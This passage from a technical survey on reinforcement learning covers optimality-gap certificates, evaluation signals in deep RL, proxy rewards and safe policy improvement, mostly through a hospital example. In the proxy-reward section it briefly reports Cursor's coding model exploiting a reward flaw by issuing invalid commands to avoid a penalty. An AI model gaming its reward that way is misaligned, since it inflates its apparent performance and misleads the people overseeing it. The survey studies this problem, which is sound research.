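ORLC needs a count for every state and action, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or the joint angles of a robot. Dann and colleagues left continuous states for future work. Researchers have since developed certificates for neural networks, but most of these bound the policy's value, not its optimality gap.

One approach is PAC-Bayes, a method from supervised learning theory that bounds the average performance of a probability distribution over networks instead of the performance of a single network. The bound equals the observed performance minus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the learned distribution and a reference distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies this method while training simulated robots. It lets the reference distribution slowly follow the learned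 one, which keeps the penalty from growing too large early in training. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the bounds became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as the policy improved, but widened again when performance fluctuated. The bounds also remained meaningful for Ant, a four-legged robot and the hardest test.

The main obstacle to this approach is that standard PAC-Bayes bounds assume independent data, but each step of an episode depends on the one before. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes this problem and addresses it by training probabilistic networks on different splits of data that are independent.

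*CORE-RL* (2026) gives a much simpler certificate for a finished policy. It runs the policy for $N$ episodes under varied conditions and uses a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality to put a lower limit on the true mean of each performance measure, such as task completion or safety violations. A policy that succeeds in 70% of 400 test episodes, for example, has a true success rate of at least 64%, with 95% confidence. The method treats the policy as a black box, so it works for a neural network of any size, but the policy must stay fixed and the test conditions must match those in use. It bounds the optimality gap only by comparing the lower limit with the maximum possible success rate of 100%, which gives a gap of at most 0.36 in this example.

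## What deep reinforcement learning shows in place of the gap

People who train neural networks by reinforcement learning rarely have a certificate for the optimality gap during training. Instead, they watch training rewards, test runs with learning switched off, the network's predictions, and comparisons with a human score or a known maximum.

### The training curve

A training curve plots the returns of the episodes that the agent plays while it learns, so exploratory actions affect it. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by taking a random one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), the share of random actions that DQN agents took fell from 100% to 10% over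 the first million steps of training and then stayed there. At about 15 decisions per second of play, a 10% share is about 1.5 random actions per second.

Random actions during training can hide a good policy. Suppose a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row, the agent acts randomly on 10% of them, and any random action spoils the attempt. An agent that has learned the task perfectly completes only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of its training episodes.

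Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar effect in simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. Random actions took DQN off high-scoring paths, and the same network did well when it always chose the action with the highest estimated value. In HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, an agent trained with PPO instead did poorly once Berseth removed the randomness from its actions, probably because it soon reached unfamiliar states. A user therefore can't correct a training curve by assuming that exploration always lowers it.

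### Evaluation runs

Researchers can measure the current policy's value separately from the effects of exploration by pausing learning and running the policy many times. With enough episodes the estimate is accurate, but it applies only to that policy and those test conditions.

In the Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues evaluated the agent after every million steps and kept the highest-scoring of the 50 policies. Its score in that comparison tends to be too high, for the reason given earlier, so a fair estimate requires new episodes.

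Test conditions can matter even more. Scores are usually normalized so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. DQN's median over 49 games was 93.5% when episodes began near the normal start and lasted up to five minutes, but 47.5% when they began at points from a human expert's games and lasted up to 30 minutes. Many of these games are deterministic, so an agent can do well from the normal start by memorizing a sequence of actions. But the length of play also changed, so the drop doesn't measure memorization alone.

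### One update away

DQN updates its network about 250,000 times between two of these evaluations. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single update can change the return. They trained simulated robots with three algorithms, 20 runs each, and saved ten policies from every run. For each of the 600 policies, they made 1,000 separate one-step updates, each with a different random batch of data, and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 time steps. The simulation and the policies were deterministic, so the differences in return came from the updates alone.

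Policies with similar average returns after an update differed widely in how much those returns varied. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common level. If that level is 4,000, up to about one update in ten leaves the policy with a return below 2,000, which makes its optimality gap more than 2,000 larger than it would be after a typical update.

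The failing policies earned reward at almost the same rate as successful ones until they made a sudden misstep, after which the robot fell or got stuck. A short test could therefore miss the problem.

Rahn and colleagues advise against simply deploying the last policy from a training run. They also tried a filter that samples further updates from each proposed policy and rejects the proposal if the worst results have become clearly worse. Within 40 updates, severe drops were rarer with the filter than in ordinary training. But each decision requires many extra runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

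In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. They replaced PPO's critic, which predicts future reward, with a network that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and they penalized distributions in which extreme outcomes are common. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten training runs.

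| Task | PPO | Filter of Rahn and colleagues | Penalty on extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% in Hopper and Walker2D, with similar final returns, but increased it by 56% in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the ordinary critic's predictions don't follow the actual returns closely. That fits their results, but they tested only four tasks.

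*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures stability differently, by making 64 randomly altered copies of a policy and finding how large the alterations must be before half the copies fail the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random variations of it, tolerated alterations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did. The ratio depended on the criterion, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

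A stable policy is more likely to keep its evaluated performance after the next update. Its optimality gap may still be large, because all the policies around it can be equally mediocre.

### Different random seeds

Two training runs with the same settings can also produce different policies, because each makes different random choices. Researchers fix these choices with a number called the seed and repeat the training with several seeds.

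Rahn and colleagues blended the parameters of two policy networks in varying proportions. When the two policies came from the same run, the blends usually performed about as well as the originals, even if the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart, but blends across different runs often performed far worse. They suggest that each run may specialize in its own family of behaviours.

Deep reinforcement learning studies often use few seeds because each run takes a lot of compute. Berseth used four, and van Hasselt and colleagues used six. If one run in five ends with a poor policy, the chance that a study sees no poor policies is 41% with four runs, 26% with six, and about 1% with 20.

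Differences between seeds give a lower bound on the gaps of the worse runs, as any comparison with a better policy does. But the gap can still be large when all runs reach the same value, because they may all have missed the same reward.

### The network's own value estimates

A network like DQN's continually predicts how much reward will follow, so it might seem able to judge its own policy. But the way it learns pushes these predictions upwards. After taking an action, it moves its estimate for that action towards

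$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $Q(s',a')$ its estimate for action $a'$ in the next state. Taking the maximum favours estimates that happen to be too high. Suppose $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for 18, the number on an Atari joystick.

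This is the selection bias described earlier, but here it accumulates because the next update uses the inflated number. If every maximum added the same error $b$, the total error would settle at $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99b$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. Real errors are less regular, but van Hasselt and colleagues prove that errors from any source can cause an upward bias, even if they average to zero across the actions.

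To measure the bias, they recorded DQN's average value estimates during training, then ran the best learned policy and calculated the discounted reward it actually earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so fast that the team plotted them on a logarithmic scale. The agent's scores fell as the estimates rose, so anyone watching only the estimates would have wrongly thought it was improving rapidly.

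Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and an older copy of it to estimate that action's value. The estimates became much more accurate, and the normalized score in Asterix rose from 70% to 180%. But Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that some overestimation persists because the older copy shares many of the network's errors. They train two sets of estimates on different samples of data, each using the other to evaluate its choices. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 games.

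Methods with a separate critic have a related problem, because the critic's values can correlate weakly with the returns. Jabs and colleagues made 10,000 different updates to PPO agents in each of four robot tasks and compared the two. The correlation was 0.74 in HalfCheetah, about 0.5 in Ant and Hopper, and only 0.20 in Walker2D, where a straight-line relationship accounts for just 4% of the variation.

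Even a perfectly accurate prediction of returns doesn't reveal the gap, since an agent that has never found a reward can correctly predict that it will earn nothing. DQN, on the other hand, played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating the value of its policy. Comparing predicted with actual returns is therefore a poor way to test the policy, although it tests the predictions well.

### Human scores and known maxima

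A human player's average score is the value of another policy, so when the agent scores lower, its gap is at least the difference between the two scores. In Private Eye, the human tester averaged 69,571 points and DQN averaged 1,788, so DQN's gap was at least about 67,800 points. This assumes the agent could have played the human's policy with the information and controls it had.

When the agent outscores the human, comparing them doesn't show how large the gap is. In Road Runner, DQN scored 18,257 points, or 233% of the human level on the normalized scale. Double DQN later scored 48,377 in the same test, so DQN's policy was at least 30,000 points below optimal.

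A known maximum is more useful if an agent can reach it. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so no policy can win by more than 21. Double DQN won by an average of 21.0 points, which leaves no measurable gap. The human-normalized score for this perfect result is only 139%, far below DQN's 1,327% in Breakout.

For most tasks, people have only a theoretical upper bound on return. Berseth describes a common approximation, the largest possible reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. A policy would have to earn that largest reward at every step to reach it, so the resulting bound on the gap is usually very loose.

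Researchers can also build tasks with a known optimum. Deep sea, from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, is a square grid in which small rewards along the way lead the agent away from the best policy. Because the designers know the best return, they can calculate the agent's average regret after 10,000 episodes. Of the agents they tested on grids from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, only Bootstrapped DQN performed well as the grids grew. A good result on deep sea is evidence that an algorithm explores well, but it doesn't give the algorithm's gap on a task with an unknown optimum.

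### The agent's best episodes

Berseth compares the agent with itself instead. The method sets the value of the learned policy against the best episodes that the agent has ever played. Suppose the environment is deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. The agent could then repeat the actions of its best episode and get the same return, $G_{\text{best}}$, so the optimal value is at least that high. The gap splits into two parts:

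$$V^{\star} - V^{\pi} = \big(V^{\star} - G_{\text{best}}\big) + \big(G_{\text{best}} - V^{\pi}\big).$$

The optimality gap has two parts, reward the agent has never found and reward it has found but hasn't learned to obtain reliably. Only the second is measurable, and since the first is never negative, the second is a lower bound on the whole gap. If a policy averages 40 and the agent's best episode earned 100, the gap is at least 60. If the best possible return is 500, the true gap is 460.

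When outcomes depend on chance, the best episode may only have been the luckiest, so Berseth instead uses the average of the best 5% of episodes. This no longer gives a lower bound. If the returns of an optimal policy follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best 5% average about 141, so the policy would appear to fall short by 41 even though it has no gap. In the hospital, the best 5% of episodes are all recoveries, so any policy that cures 60% of patients would appear to fall short by 0.40.

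Berseth acknowledges that the measure may be too high and therefore also tested deterministic games, where the shortfall remained. On five Atari games chosen to represent the full collection, DQN and PPO reached only a little over 30% of the performance of their best experience, measured from the starting policy. In HalfCheetah the difference was small.

More training didn't remove the shortfall in Space Invaders. Larger networks increased the shortfall in two Atari games and in HalfCheetah. Berseth concludes that failing to learn from good behaviour often limits these algorithms more than failing to find it.

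An exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, also increased the shortfall. Berseth reads this as a sign that learning from experience had become harder. But the agents' returns improved too, and the optimal value of a game doesn't depend on how the agent explores, so their true gaps must have shrunk. The measured shortfall can grow because the agent has discovered more of a gap that was already there. In the example above, if the policy improves from 40 to 50 and the best episode from 100 to 150, the measured shortfall grows from 60 to 100 while the true gap falls from 460 to 450.

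### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the result. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. As with the hospital's success rate, no model can score above 100%, so a model that solves 98% of the problems has a gap of at most 0.02.

If the checker accepts at least one answer to each problem on a fixed list, a table of accepted answers is a policy that scores 100%, and the gap between the model and that table is the model's failure rate. But the table would be useless on new problems. Developers want to know how far the model is from the best score that a network of its size, with its limits on time and length, could reach on problems it hasn't seen. Nobody knows that maximum. Some problems may be beyond any such network, and a checker with contradictory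 tests may accept no answer at all.

Repeated attempts provide some evidence of the gap. Suppose a model answers each of 500 problems 64 times. 60% of its attempts are correct, but it solves 85% of the problems at least once. The model can therefore produce accepted answers to many problems that it often gets wrong, much as DQN's best episodes were far better than its usual play.

The 25-point difference may overstate what further training could gain on new problems, because some of the successes may be luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a long number or a working program, so the difference is more informative for those problems.

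A stalled score is weak evidence too, as the plateau in *BroRL* showed.

### When the reward is a proxy

A checker may accept a program that passes every test but fails on cases the tests leave out. The reward is then a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of what the designers want. The sampled return is a sample of the policy's value in proxy reward, but not of its value to users. Every signal in this section and every certificate in the last has the same problem if it is based on the proxy.

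The Atari agents also learned from a proxy. Van Hasselt and colleagues judged them by game score, but during training they limited every reward to between −1 and 1. A 500-point target therefore counted the same as a one-point target. Suppose a player has time each minute either to hit 60 small targets or to hit one large one, and nothing better is possible:

| Policy | Training reward per minute | Gap in training reward | Score per minute | Gap in score |
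|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the large target | 1 | 59 | 500 | 0 |
| Hit the small targets | 60 | 0 | 60 | 440 |

When an agent switches from the large target to the small ones, its gap in training reward closes completely, but its gap in score rises from 0 to 440. Its training curve would rise sixtyfold. If its records contain only the limited rewards, the fall in score does not appear in them.

Discounting also makes the reward differ from the score. At 15 decisions per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 30 seconds away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. A policy that gives up a large later reward for a small early one can therefore be optimal under the training objective but score poorly in the game.

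A reward can also leave out a quality that users care about. Rahn and colleagues describe two policies for a one-legged hopping robot that earn similar returns. One has a curved gait that is sometimes faster but tends to fail after small changes to the network. The other moves upright and is very stable, so someone building a real robot would probably prefer it. In the Walker2D experiment above, training methods with comparable returns differed fourfold in this kind of stability.

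A small proxy gap does guarantee a small real gap under one condition. Suppose the proxy value of every policy is within $\eta$ of its real value. The proxy can then underrate the best policy by at most $\eta$ and overrate the current one by at most $\eta$, so

$$\text{real gap} \le \text{proxy gap} + 2\eta.$$

A hospital's program might be rewarded for recovery at discharge when the real goal is recovery after six months. If the two recovery rates differ by at most 5 percentage points under every policy, an optimality gap of 0.02 on the proxy implies a gap of at most 0.12 on the real goal.

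The hospital can't compare the two measures for every policy, only for those it has used, and training moves the program towards policies with high proxy scores, including those whose scores are too high. If real quality and the proxy's error are independent across the candidate policies and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the top-scoring candidate's apparent lead over the average candidate is error. The share can be larger when a program learns to exploit a flaw in the reward, as Cursor's coding model did by issuing invalid commands to avoid a penalty.

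The hospital can reduce this danger by following a random sample of patients for six months after each major policy change. This measures the real value of the policy those patients received, but the result arrives six months late and the best achievable six-month recovery rate remains unknown.

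## Safeguards that compare the policy with a known baseline

A hospital that can't bound its program's optimality gap can still ask whether the program does at least as well as current practice, the baseline policy. This question is easier because answering it requires the values of the two policies but not the optimal value. The hospital knows from its records that the baseline succeeds with 70% of patients, so the only unknown is the value of the program's policy.

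The hospital needs only a lower limit on the policy's success rate to conclude that the policy beats 70%. By the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% lower limit after $n$ patients is the observed success rate minus $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$. This margin shrinks to about 0.10 at $n = 150$, so if the policy truly succeeds with 80% of patients, its expected lower limit reaches 70% at about that size. About half of such tests would still fall short with 150 patients, and a 90% chance of passing takes about 300. Smaller improvements take many more patients to prove, and a policy with a true rate of 72% needs about 3,745 before its expected lower limit reaches 70%.

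Those patients have to be treated under a policy that may turn out to be worse. Some methods avoid this by using old records, and others limit how much worse the results can be during the trial.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Past records can stand in for a trial if the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. Suppose the hospital has given drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, at random, and wants to know how well always giving B would work. Among 1,000 patients, 100 received B and 80 of them recovered. Each patient on B represents ten patients under the new policy, so the estimated recovery rate is 80 × 10 / 1,000 = 80%.

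This is importance sampling. For an episode with several decisions, it multiplies the sampled return $R$ by one ratio per decision:

$$\hat V = R\,\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, and $\pi_b(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the old policy took it. The estimate is correct on average, but the product can become enormous. With two decisions like the one above, a patient who received B twice counts a hundredfold, and only about ten of the 1,000 patients did.

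*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how badly this affects ordinary statistical bounds. It uses 100,000 episodes of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. Returns lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle exceed a billion. The largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

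| Method | 95% lower limit on the policy's value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| A bound that uses the observed variance | −129,703 |
| A bound that uses the whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| The new bound of Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

The new bound caps every weighted return at a threshold, here about 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the policy's true value. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the limit. Comparing a policy with a baseline requires only a lower limit, so the method works well for that purpose. It doesn't help to estimate the optimal value, because a capped average can't give an upper limit on the value of any policy.

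If the new policy uses a treatment that the old one never used, the records contain nothing about it. The method counts those cases as zero, so the lower limit remains valid but may be far too low.

### Searching for an improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same team turned this test into a method for finding better policies. The user chooses a minimum value, such as the baseline's, and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then has a chance of at most $\delta$ of returning a policy below the minimum. It works as follows:

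1. It puts a fifth of the recorded episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. It searches the training set for the policy with the highest predicted value among those likely to pass the test.
3. It computes a lower limit for this one candidate from the test set.
4. If the limit is at least the chosen minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

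Testing the candidate on separate data avoids the selection bias described earlier. When data are scarce, the algorithm also restricts its search to policies near the original one, which prevents it from choosing a candidate that merely fits the training set. In Mountain Car, this restriction meant that a proven improvement took 400 episodes instead of 900.

Those figures are for the strict bound. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict bounds are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use approximations. Thomas and colleagues tried one that estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and they found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Its error rate can exceed $\delta$ for some distributions, but in their experiments no method wrongly accepted a policy in more than 0.6% of cases, compared with the permitted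 5%.

The algorithm can also run in rounds. In each round, it uses the best accepted policy to collect more episodes, tests a new candidate, and adds it to the list of accepted policies if it passes. Each round adds another chance of accepting a bad policy. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds by $2\delta$, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A hospital that plans 20 rounds can keep the total at or below 5% by allowing each round an error probability of 0.25%, but this doubles the 150 patients in the simple calculation above to 300.

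### Changing only what the data cover

Another group of methods starts from a fixed dataset and changes the baseline only where there is enough evidence. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the aim, called safe policy improvement, with a permitted loss $\zeta$. The new policy must satisfy

$$P\big(V^{\pi_{\text{new}}} \ge V^{\pi_b} - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

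Despite the name, a policy can meet this condition and be slightly worse than the baseline.

The best-known algorithm comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). It counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes the action as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the best of the actions that meet the threshold. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records for one type of patient, with drug A used in 80% of cases, B in 15% and C in 5%. With a threshold of 100, there is enough data on A and B but not on C, which has only 50 records. If B has better results than A, the new policy gives B to 95% of these patients and still gives C to 5%.

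Meeting a threshold high enough for the formal guarantee takes a lot of data. For a single choice between two drugs, with a permitted loss of 0.05 and 95% confidence, a simple Hoeffding calculation shows that about 2,950 records of each drug are needed. A task with many states needs many records in each state where the policy is to change. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount of data substantial and presents a user-chosen threshold as the practical alternative. But a low threshold gives weaker protection. In grid-world tests with randomly collected data, the 2017 algorithm was not completely safe when the threshold was ten or less and the data contained at most 20 episodes.

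Later work relaxes some of these requirements:

- *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a rule that permits small changes where data are scarce.
- When people made the recorded decisions, nobody may know the baseline's exact probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the same data and still prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline.
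- The 2025 paper on parametric structure reduces the amount of data needed by using known relations within the task. If a side effect is equally likely in two states, for example, records from one state are also evidence about the other.

These guarantees mostly concern fixed datasets and small tables of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks that learn while acting, using the agent's own current policy as the baseline. The paper proves that performance improves steadily if each update stays within a certain neighbourhood of that policy, and links this result to how well the network predicts rewards and next states. On 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives, including PPO. Because the baseline changes as the agent learns, the method aims to prevent sudden drops in performance but doesn't ensure that the agent does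 better than an outside standard, such as current medical practice.

### Results that staff can check after every patient

Once a new policy is in use, staff will want to check the results continually and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a single check. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each patient, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The hospital can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

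A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted error among all future patients. Allow an error probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$ at patient $n$, which is 2.5% at the first patient, 0.8% at the second, and so on. These amounts sum to 5% even if the trial never ends. The margin at patient $n$ is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

After 150 patients the margin is 0.21 instead of 0.10, and a policy with a true success rate of 80% needs about 820 patients before its expected lower limit reaches 70%. A tighter sequence, whose margin contains the slowly growing $\ln\ln n$ term that ORLC also uses, needs about 370. The extra patients are needed because the hospital is free to stop early. With the simple version, the lower limit for a policy that succeeds with 95% of patients typically reaches 70% after about 100 patients. With a matching upper limit, the hospital can typically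 tell after about 60 patients that a policy with a 40% success rate is worse than the baseline.

Both kinds of interval assume that the policy stays fixed and that results are independent. Degenne and colleagues point out that an online shop can't treat a returning customer's purchases as independent results, so they adapt their test by assigning each customer to one version for the whole trial. Similarly, 150 visits by 30 patients give the hospital less evidence than single visits by 150 patients.

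### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. They require that, after every round $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the value of the baseline, $\mu_{I_s}$ is the value of the option used in round $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share that the company is willing to risk.

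Suppose the hospital sets $\alpha$ at 5%. Current practice would produce 700 expected recoveries over 1,000 patients, so the hospital must keep at least 665. Giving current practice to 950 patients produces 950 × 0.70 = 665 expected recoveries. The hospital can therefore give the other 50 a policy that might fail every time.

The hospital can't start with those 50 patients, because the condition has to hold after every patient. Each patient on the baseline adds 0.70 − 0.665 = 0.035 recoveries to the budget, and each patient on a policy that might always fail uses up 0.665. So the hospital has to treat 19 patients with current practice before it can try the new policy on the twentieth.

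The budget grows once there is evidence that the new policy sometimes works. If 40 of the 50 patients recover, the simple confidence sequence gives a lower limit of 47%. Each of those patients then counts as a loss of at most 0.194 instead of 0.665, which leaves the hospital a budget of about 23.5 expected recoveries. That is enough to treat another 120 patients with the new policy, even if the lower limit never rises again.

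Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, automates this calculation. Before each round it does the following:

1. It computes upper and lower limits for every option, using intervals that hold in all rounds at once.
2. It selects the option with the highest upper limit, as an ordinary optimistic algorithm would.
3. It adds up the lower limits of all the options used so far, including this one, and subtracts the required total.
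4. If the result is not negative, it uses the selected option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

With $K$ alternatives and $n$ rounds, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what an ordinary optimistic algorithm loses, and the second is the price of caution. In the hospital, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is about 29. A simpler strategy would use the baseline until the budget could cover any later losses, but this multiplies the whole first term by about 29. Wu and colleagues prove that some extra term of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the condition only has to hold at the end. The price is much lower if the baseline is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly worse, since the hospital then loses little while it rebuilds its budget.

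### What the budget protects

The budget protects the total number of recoveries, not each patient. After treating 950 patients with current practice, the hospital could give the next 50 a policy that always fails and still meet the condition. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires the expected reward in every episode to stay close to the baseline's. The hospital can satisfy this by giving every patient a 5% chance of receiving the new policy. Each patient then has at least a 66.5% chance of recovery before the draw, although a patient who is then assigned a bad policy is no better off.

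*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the condition to the rewards actually received, and suggests this for fields such as health care and investment. That makes sense if the baseline gives a steady return. In the hospital, current practice would often break the rule by bad luck. After 20 patients the rule requires at least 14 recoveries, and a treatment that succeeds 70% of the time has a 39% chance of producing fewer. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) reject a condition on actual rewards because even the optimal policy could violate it.

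Garcelon and colleagues extend the budget to tasks with several steps. In these tasks, an action can look harmless at first but lead to a state from which the baseline can't recover. For example, patients may tolerate a drug well, but the drug may make the usual follow-up treatment ineffective. If the task never restarts, going back to the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget for a long time. Garcelon and colleagues therefore use a learned model to compute a pessimistic value for each whole policy, and they check the budget before the policy starts. In tasks with separate episodes, each one starts afresh, so the check is simpler and closely resembles the one for bandits.

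One test of the method used a simulated warehouse whose manager decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs, the cautious algorithm never broke its condition, while the ordinary optimistic version often did in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. The cautious algorithm took longer to learn, especially with a small $\alpha$.

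For episodic tasks, the number of episodes spent on the baseline provably grows only logarithmically. But the bound contains the factor $H^5S^2A$, which is already 20 million for ten steps, ten states and two actions.

### Releasing a policy in stages

Staged release gives a new policy to a small, random share of users and raises the share as evidence accumulates. Wu and colleagues describe a test on a small percentage of traffic as standard practice among internet companies. With the budget, we can calculate how large each stage may be. If the new policy's lower limit is $\lambda$, a share $p$ of patients costs at most $p(\mu_0 - \lambda)$ recoveries per patient, and this must not exceed $\alpha\mu_0$. For a baseline of 70% and a permitted loss of 5% of recoveries:

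| Proven lower limit of the new policy | Largest share of patients who may receive it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 65% | 70% |
| 66.5% or more | 100% |

The hospital has to choose the patients at random. If it releases the policy first to a ward with mild cases, the observed success rate will be higher than the policy would achieve with other patients. The limit also has to come from a confidence sequence, because the hospital checks it repeatedly before deciding whether to expand the release.

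Logged data can sometimes justify a larger first stage. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) presents SEA, an algorithm that uses logged data to compute upper and lower confidence limits on a policy's performance without running the policy. SEA uses these limits to decide when to deploy a new model, and the paper proves that this procedure is safe.

### Exploring with some users to protect others

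Users differ in how much risk they accept. In *Tiered Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) propose running two policies at once. One explores with risk-tolerant users, such as paid volunteers, and the other uses what the first has learned to serve cautious users. Their other examples include free and paying customers of the same online service.

The two policies treat uncertainty in opposite ways. In the simplest version, the tolerant group receives the treatment with the highest upper limit, and the cautious group receives the one with the highest lower limit. A treatment with few results has a low lower limit, so the cautious group doesn't receive it until the tolerant group has tested it thoroughly.

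This separation doesn't help in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any pair of algorithms and any sufficiently large number of episodes $K$, there is a task in which the cautious group's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. A single algorithm that serves everyone has the same lower bound. The cautious group's bound holds even if the tolerant group ignores its own reward and collects the most useful data it can. The hard tasks depend on $K$, since they are again the ones in which the treatments differ too little for the data to distinguish them.

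If every suboptimal action has an action gap of at least a fixed amount $\Delta_{\min}$, the cautious group's total regret stays below a constant however many episodes follow. In the same setting, any algorithm that serves everyone alike has regret that grows at least as fast as $\log K$. For $A$ treatments whose gaps are all equal, the constant is of order $A/\Delta_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors. The exploring algorithm can keep its near-optimal regret, so the tolerant users don't have to lose more than they would under an ordinary learning algorithm.

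This is because a good exploring algorithm uses the best treatment most of the time. That treatment soon has a high observed success rate and a narrow margin, and therefore the highest lower limit. The probability that the cautious group receives a worse treatment falls so quickly that its sum over all future patients is finite. Unlike the optimistic algorithm, the cautious group doesn't keep returning to the worse treatment, because that treatment has a lower observed success rate and fewer results. *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* also proves constant regret for tasks with several steps, whether there is one optimal policy or more.

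The theorems assume that both groups respond to treatment in the same way, which is doubtful in medicine. Suppose treatment A succeeds with 80% of volunteers and B with 70%, but the cautious patients are older, and for them A succeeds 60% of the time and B 75%. The cautious policy would learn from the volunteers to choose A, and more volunteers would only strengthen the apparent evidence for A. The policy's gap for the older patients would stay at 0.15. In the basic framework the program doesn't use the cautious group's results, although Huang and colleagues note that it could. Using them wouldn't solve the problem if the program pooled both groups' data.

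### When the baseline is a poor guide

All these comparisons depend on the baseline's value, and a hospital may have it wrong. If current practice succeeds with 75% of patients but the hospital estimates 70% from its records, a policy with a success rate of 72% can pass the test and make results worse. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) argues that companies usually have plenty of data on the strategy they already use. When the baseline's value is less certain, Wu and colleagues use an upper limit on it instead, and prove that the regret bound keeps the same order.

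Even a perfect record of past results can give an outdated baseline. Suppose a milder form of the disease spreads, and current practice would now cure 80% of patients instead of 70%. A new policy that cures 75% would pass a test against the old figure, even though switching patients to it would lower their chance of recovery. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if conditions change, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

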